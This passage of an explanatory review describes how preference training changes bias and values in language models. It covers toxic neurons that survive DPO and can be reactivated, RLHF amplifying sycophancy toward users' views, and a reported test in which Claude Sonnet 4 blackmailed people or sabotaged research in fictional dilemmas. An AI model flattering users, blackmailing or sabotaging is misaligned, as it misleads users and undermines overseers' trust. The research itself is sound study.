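|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

After SFT and DPO, three of the four models had a larger gap than their base versions. In the larger Llama, SFT caused nearly all of the increase. DPO after SFT clearly widened the gap in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B, while the changes in the other two models were within the margin of error.

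Ovalle and colleagues write that applying DPO directly to the base models significantly reduced the gap in three of the four, but their confidence intervals support this only for the two Pythia models. With the same kind of preference data, the gap hardly changed in Llama 7B and more than doubled in Llama 13B.

"Negative regard" covers more than prejudice. In one example, the base model continued a sentence about an openly bigender person by remarking that transitioning is slow. The DPO model wrote that the person was living a lie and feared her bosses would fire her. The first claim is demeaning, but the second describes something that does happen. Ovalle and colleagues read a sample of the continuations that had become much more negative and found that the common themes were social rejection, hardship and sexual content. Some of these stories may be sympathetic, but a model that writes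 a tragic story whenever somebody comes out still treats these people differently from everyone else.

Developers could easily have missed this result. Ovalle and colleagues surveyed the bias tests used for 15 leading chat models of the time and found that they focused on men and women, with little coverage of other gender identities.

### What DPO changes inside the model

If preference training removed the parts of a model that produce abuse, the abuse should not come back under a different kind of prompt. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for those parts in GPT-2 before and after DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless text. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds something to the model's internal state, x:

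contribution = f(k · x) × v

The vector k determines which internal states activate the neuron, and v is the vector the neuron then adds. The function f is close to zero when k · x is negative. For some neurons, v makes insults and swearwords more likely.

Lee and colleagues found that DPO left these toxic vectors almost unchanged. Many small changes elsewhere in the model shifted its internal state so that it activated those neurons less. Suppose a neuron's k · x is 2 for some prompt, and training lowers it by 2.5, to −0.5. The neuron is now inactive, but a prompt that raises the value by 3 will activate it again. Lee and colleagues made the trained model toxic again by making a few of these neurons easier to activate.

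In 2025, Yushi Yang and colleagues revised this account after studying four models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They found that dampening the toxic neurons explained at most about a quarter of DPO's effect. The rest came from small changes across very many neurons, including some that push the text away from toxicity. In their account, DPO still leaves the toxic neurons in place.

Both studies concern swearing and abuse, which differ from stereotypes such as the association between a dialect and laziness. A model can avoid a slur by lowering the probability of that particular word, but a stereotype can influence which of two applicants the model recommends even when the answer contains no objectionable words.

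### Is the change only on the surface?

"Surface" can refer to a model's behaviour or to its internal workings, and the evidence differs between the two. Lee and colleagues' result supports the claim about internal workings, because neurons that can produce abuse remained after training. But a small internal change can have wide effects on behaviour. If a model rarely produces slurs in ordinary use, its users benefit whether or not some neurons could still produce them. Those neurons matter more to developers who release a model's weights, since anyone can then look for ways to reactivate them.

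The best behavioural evidence for the claim comes from Hofmann and colleagues, whose dialect test leaves little doubt about what the model is responding to. They also tested other dialects and deliberately noisy text, and found that a general bias against non-standard English couldn't explain the results. The main weakness is that they compared only two models, both now old. Bai and colleagues show that a model can score very well on explicit tests and still be prejudiced, but they don't show that preference training failed to reduce the prejudice. Sun and colleagues' main result is weakened by the double meaning of "black".

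Other results point to deeper change. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models did. These prompts contain no sign that they test for prejudice, so the improvement can't come just from recognising sensitive questions, though it might come from a generally more polite style.

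GenderAlign also had some effect on WinoGender, a test that doesn't require the model to give an opinion. It measures whether a model gives "she" a higher probability in sentences about occupations that employ more women. DPO on GenderAlign lowered the average strength of this correlation from 0.43 to 0.37 in the smaller Llama 2 model and from 0.59 to 0.55 in the larger one. DPO on HH-RLHF lowered it to 0.36 in the smaller model but raised it to 0.69 in the larger. The changes from GenderAlign are modest, but they are changes in the word probabilities themselves. The toxicity reductions that Ali and colleagues got from DPO are less informative here, because they measured toxicity in answers to prompts that were openly about gender.

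Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning is the strongest sign that indirect associations can change, since it more than halved the stereotyped pairings on prompts the model hadn't seen. But it used SFT, so it doesn't show whether preference pairs could do the same. A developer could test this by training two copies of one SFT model with DPO, one on pairs that name a group and the other on pairs that only imply it through dialect, names or dress. Both copies would then get the same direct and indirect tests. If the second copy improved on new indirect tests and the first didn't, the surviving prejudice would come from a gap in the data, which developers could fill. If neither improved, the training method would more likely be the limit.

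## Effects beyond the trained questions

A preference pair concerns one prompt, but each training step changes parameters that the model also uses for other prompts. Pairs about headscarves may therefore affect what the model writes about turbans, Sunday working or taxes. A pair does not determine how far the model will generalise. If the Against answer is preferred to the For answer on religious dress, the model could learn to defend religious practice, to side with employees, to write more warmly, or to agree with whoever is asking, since each of these fits the pair equally well.

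### Training one value and getting others

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tested how training on preference pairs that favour a single value changes a model's other behaviour. They pooled four public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and used a Mistral model to list the values each answer expressed. They then built a training set for each of 15 values, including fairness, honesty, empathy, deception and violence, using pairs in which only one answer expressed the value. If that answer was labelled as rejected, they swapped the labels to make it the preferred one.

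Arora and colleagues had to swap about half of the labels. Fairness appeared only in the chosen answer in 6,286 pairs and only in the rejected one in 6,132. Honesty appeared slightly more often in the rejected answer than in the chosen one. They warn that ordinary preference data can change a model's values unintentionally, but by their counts the original datasets only weakly favor or disfavor most of these values.

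The researchers ran DPO on eight open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Three were base models, and five had already been through SFT or further training. Each trained model answered 6,360 positively, negatively or neutrally framed prompts on 212 political issues. The researchers then used the Mistral model to list the values in the answers. In some runs, the system prompt also included an instruction to express the target value. The table shows averages of the published rates at which the target value appeared.

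| Models | No intervention | System prompt only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| Five post-trained models | 2.8% | 34.4% | 4.2% | 39.2% |

DPO alone barely changed the post-trained models, and most of the change in the last column came from the system prompt. The main spillover results combine DPO with the system prompt, so for these five models they mainly show what happens when a developer tells a model to express a value. The system prompt had no effect on the base models until DPO made them more responsive to it.

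With both methods, these were the most common values in the post-trained models' answers:

| Target value | Most common values in the answers |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness, justice, respect, inclusivity, transparency |
| Honesty | Honesty, respect, transparency, fairness, accuracy |
| Open-mindedness | Open-mindedness, empathy, inclusivity, understanding, respect |
| Deception | Transparency, accountability, understanding, respect, justice |

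Some of this spillover may come from overlapping labels, since one sentence about equal treatment can be labelled both "fairness" and "justice". The lists also show which values were common, without subtracting how often the models expressed them before. The post-trained models hardly expressed deception at all, which Arora and colleagues attribute to earlier safety training. That is a more plausible explanation of the deception result than pairs for deception teaching the opposite value, transparency.

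The labels also match readers' judgments better for some values than for others. Three people checked 100 answers for each value. At least one of them saw the intended value in 99% of the violence examples and 84% of the honesty examples, but only 69% for fairness, 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy. The three had no label in common on 46% of the examples. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect chatbots to be empathetic and so mark empathy only when it is unusually strong. Even if they are right, most of the chosen answers in the empathy set, the largest of the 15, wouldn't strike a reader as empathetic.

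If training for fairness does make a model appeal more to justice and equality, it might also shift the model's answers on religious dress. Those words fit arguments against bans better than arguments for them, so a developer who trains for fairness could get more Against answers without choosing them. Arora and colleagues had thousands of answers on political issues but counted values rather than stances, so their results can't confirm this.

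Arora and colleagues also report that training on each value made the models more empathetic and validating in tests of human-like language. The abstract calls the models more "sycophantic", but the researchers didn't measure whether the models agreed with users more often. A model can tell a worker that her frustration is understandable and still give her a Balanced answer about dress codes. A 2026 experiment by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, which Arora and colleagues cite, suggests that warmth can lead to agreement. Several models fine-tuned to sound warmer became more sycophantic and made more factual errors.

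Training for positive values such as honesty and empathy also made the models refuse more harmful requests. Training for creativity made them refuse fewer, and it reduced refusals more than training for deception or violence did. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed all of these effects.

### Telling users what they want to hear

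Suppose one user writes, "I'm a Muslim nurse and I think headscarf bans are cruel. Should employers be allowed to ban religious dress?" Another writes, "I run a shop and I think staff should leave religion at home," and asks the same question. A sycophantic model answers no to the nurse and yes to the shop owner.

Preference pairs can teach a model to repeat the user's view even when neither side wins more often overall. If Against wins in 1,000 pairs with the nurse's prompt and For wins in 1,000 pairs with the shop owner's prompt, an audit that counts stances will find no lean, but the model can satisfy all 2,000 pairs by agreeing with the user. The Swiss party pairs had the same structure, except that those prompts named the party whose position the user wanted to read.

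In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models political questions from invented users who described their own views, and the larger models more often gave the answer the user would favour. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced part of this tendency to human preference labels. Their main finding from existing preference data, as summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), was that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

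Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training magnifies this preference. They divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that don't. If p is the share of agreeing answers before training, the best possible model under RLHF changes that share by

p × (1 − p) × (m_agree − m_other) / Z

Here m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m_other is the same average over the rest, and Z is the average over all answers. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, so their formulas look different.)

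Suppose labellers prefer the answer that agrees with the user 57% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.3. With β = 0.1, m_agree is exp(3), or about 20, times as large as m_other. If the model agreed with users 20% of the time before training, it will agree 83% of the time afterward. If it agreed only once in a thousand answers, the rate will rise to 2%. Facts that a model reliably states correctly therefore have some protection, because the model rarely wrote the agreeing answer before training. There is probably less protection on questions about religious dress, where no fact rules out either side.

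Only pairs that compare an agreeing answer with a non-agreeing one can create the score gap, and the type of answer that wins more often doesn't always score higher. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap depends on the average log-odds of agreement winning. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine comparisons and 1% of the time in a tenth, where its flattery is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of the time on average, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model will tend to score non-agreeing answers higher. This keeps the model from learning to agree more only if training changes it slightly. With a low β, which lets the model move further from its starting point, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can reverse the effect.

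Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor answers that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its SFT version.

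These tests show that preference training can amplify agreement with factual errors. They included no religious or partisan users asking about values, so the size of the effect on such questions is uncertain. It could be larger, since a reward model can't favour a correct answer when there isn't one, or smaller, if labellers reward balance. Movva and colleagues found that asserting a definite opinion lowered an answer's chance of being preferred in PRISM, but their estimate didn't separate opinions the user shared from those the user didn't.

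Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are most biased towards agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares any misconception in it. PRISM participants did both, as do LMArena's voters. Having other people label the same PRISM answers would test the conjecture.

The risk also applies to deployed models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and said the company had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. Users who like being agreed with may give a thumbs-up to an answer that doesn't help them.

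As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it:

penalty = β × log(m_agree / m_other)

In the earlier example the minimal penalty is 0.3, which cancels the score gap and keeps agreement at 20%. The paper proposing this penalty doesn't test it in training, but it cites a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a model expresses it through selective framing.

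The penalty also applies only to false beliefs. The nurse's view isn't false, and a Balanced answer has to include her argument, so a crude detector might penalise the model for including it. For value questions, it may be better to show labellers the same answers under both users' prompts and mark Balanced as chosen each time, so that agreement with the user no longer predicts which answer is chosen. Kumar and colleagues reduced reward models' identity bias in a similar way.

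### Opinions from neutral conversations

Labellers' opinions might also reach a model through preference pairs unrelated to them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case of such transfer between models. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This worked when both models started from the same parameters. Human labellers don't share parameters with a language model, so any transfer from them would have to come through the answers they chose.

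An informal 2026 experiment, not peer-reviewed, tested for that kind of transfer. The researchers used only PRISM's unguided conversations to make about 600 pairs for each of four countries, with the participant's highest-scored answer as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected. They used DPO with β = 0.1 to train a separate copy of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on each country's pairs.

The test used international survey questions, mostly unrelated to the training conversations. The researchers scored how closely the probabilities each model gave to the answer options matched the answers of people in each country, with 1 being a perfect match. If opinions had transferred, each model's answers should have moved closer to those of people in its own country.

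| Training country | Match with own country, minus average match with the other three |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.033 |

All four confidence intervals include zero. The signs of the scores are also what one would expect if nothing had transferred. Every model, wherever its pairs came from, matched American and British opinion best, at about 0.74, and Chilean and Mexican opinion less well, at 0.70 to 0.72. A model unaffected by its country's pairs would therefore score above zero if that country were the United States or the United Kingdom and below zero otherwise.

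The writing style changed slightly. The American model used more colons and the British model more question marks. A classifier correctly identified which model wrote an answer 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

This is weak evidence that neutral pairs are safe. The model was tiny, and each country contributed only 600 labels. The researchers accepted pairs whose scores differed by as little as 2 points out of 100, so some of the labels may have been close to random. A model this small may also answer survey questions too erratically for a modest change to show. National averages also hide much of the disagreement within each country, so grouping labellers by their views on religion might reveal an effect that this test couldn't.

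By contrast, sycophantic agreement can transfer through neutral data in preference training, according to the title of the 2026 paper that describes Olmo 3's pairs. The two results don't contradict each other, because a habit of agreeing is different from a country's opinions. A developer would need to test for each separately.

### Adding the missing reason

All these effects are possible partly because a pair doesn't record why one answer won. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a written explanation to each pair. A language model saw the prompt, both answers and the label, and wrote a rationale for the choice. Training then used

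loss = DPO loss − γ × log π(rationale)

where π(rationale) is the probability that the model in training gives to the explanation when asked why the chosen answer is better, and γ sets how much the explanation counts. The model therefore learns to produce the explanation as well as to favour the chosen answer.

On one set of general instructions, this method needed 3,000 pairs to beat the SFT model about 60% of the time, while ordinary DPO needed 9,000. Its answers were also less than a fifth as long. This is promising for divisive questions, where a preference for longer answers can be mistaken for a preference for balance. The content of the rationales also mattered. A model trained on shuffled rationales, each attached to the wrong pair, won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the correct ones, and a model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%.

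These rationales explain the label but may not give the labeller's actual reason. If a labeller chose Against only because For was badly written, the model that writes the rationale might instead attribute the choice to Against's respect for religious minorities. Training would then teach a political reason that the labeller never had, perhaps more effectively than training on the pair alone. Asking labellers for their reasons costs more but avoids this problem if they know their reasons and report them honestly. Just and colleagues didn't test contested questions.

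Reward models can have the same problem. Some now write an explanation before they choose a winner, but developers usually train them only on whether the choice was right. In *R-Align* (2026), Lai, Huang and colleagues call a correct choice with the wrong reasons "spurious correctness". For example, a reward model that prefers Balanced answers for their tidy headings could look perfect in testing until it sees a For answer with tidy headings. They found that comparing a reward model's reasons with reference explanations helps predict the final chatbot's quality, beyond what the accuracy of its choices shows. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that training on verdicts alone made the explanations more superficial, with more generic comments about style. Adding training on reasons improved the explanations' agreement with human reasoning by 12.13% on similar data, but by only 1.4%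 on a different kind.

Developers have also put reasons into the example answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at Anthropic, which mostly used SFT. The researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in fictional dilemmas, which it did 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well reduced the rate only to 15%. Selecting the examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

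The researchers got a similar improvement from conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This took 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for examples that resembled the test. They think the model learned principles it could apply elsewhere. But they produced the better answers by giving the model extra instructions and, in the advice set, by having Claude revise its drafts against its constitution, so the answers may have improved in ways besides containing more reasons.

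In a much simpler experiment, reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions.

| Training answers | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3% |
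| Examples with an irrelevant sentence | 62.5% |
| Examples with the sentence "I always put my final answer in a box" (paraphrased) | 94.5% |

The irrelevant sentence produced most of the gain, even though it only mentioned that the question belonged to a larger set. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, down to 21.5%. Without this control, they might have credited the whole increase to the stated rule. The sentence about boxes is also more of a policy than a reason, because it doesn't explain why anyone would want boxes.

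Their experiment on animal welfare deals with something closer to a social question. They trained models on advice about food, clothing, pests and pets. One set of answers gave moral reasons for sparing animals, while another kept the practical recommendations but gave mostly practical reasons. Models trained on the moral reasons showed more concern for animals on new prompts and still answered coding questions normally.

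On divisive questions, the reasons given in a preferred answer could affect other answers in ways that are harder to control. If the preferred answer opposes a ban on religious dress because it would make recruitment difficult, the model may learn something about recruitment. If the answer says that nobody should have to choose between faith and work, the model may also change its answers on prayer breaks, Sabbath leave and religious objections to medical procedures. A developer who wanted to change only the model's answer on dress codes might do better to use the recruitment argument.

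Later training can also undo what a model learned from reasoned answers. De la Fuente and Conmy took a larger Qwen model that other researchers had trained on written principles and reasoned answers to reduce harmful behaviour in fictional scenarios. After further SFT on ordinary, harmless examples, the model lost up to 88% of the improvement. A version that had first been trained on documents about the principles lost up to 39%. They ran each test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but developers should repeat any test of balance after the last stage of training.

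None of these experiments combined reasons with preference pairs on contested social questions. The most useful test would use similar-looking questions that need different answers. A developer could mark Balanced as better than For on religious dress and attach the reason that people disagree about values. The developer could also mark an accurate answer as better than a two-sided one on EU law and attach the reason that a court has settled the point. A second copy of the model would get the same pairs with irrelevant sentences in place of the reasons. Both copies would then answer new questions, such as whether schools should serve halal meals and whether vaccines cause autism. If only the first copy gave both sides on the meals and a plain "no" on the vaccines, it would have learned something from the reasons that the second copy did not learn from the pairs alone.
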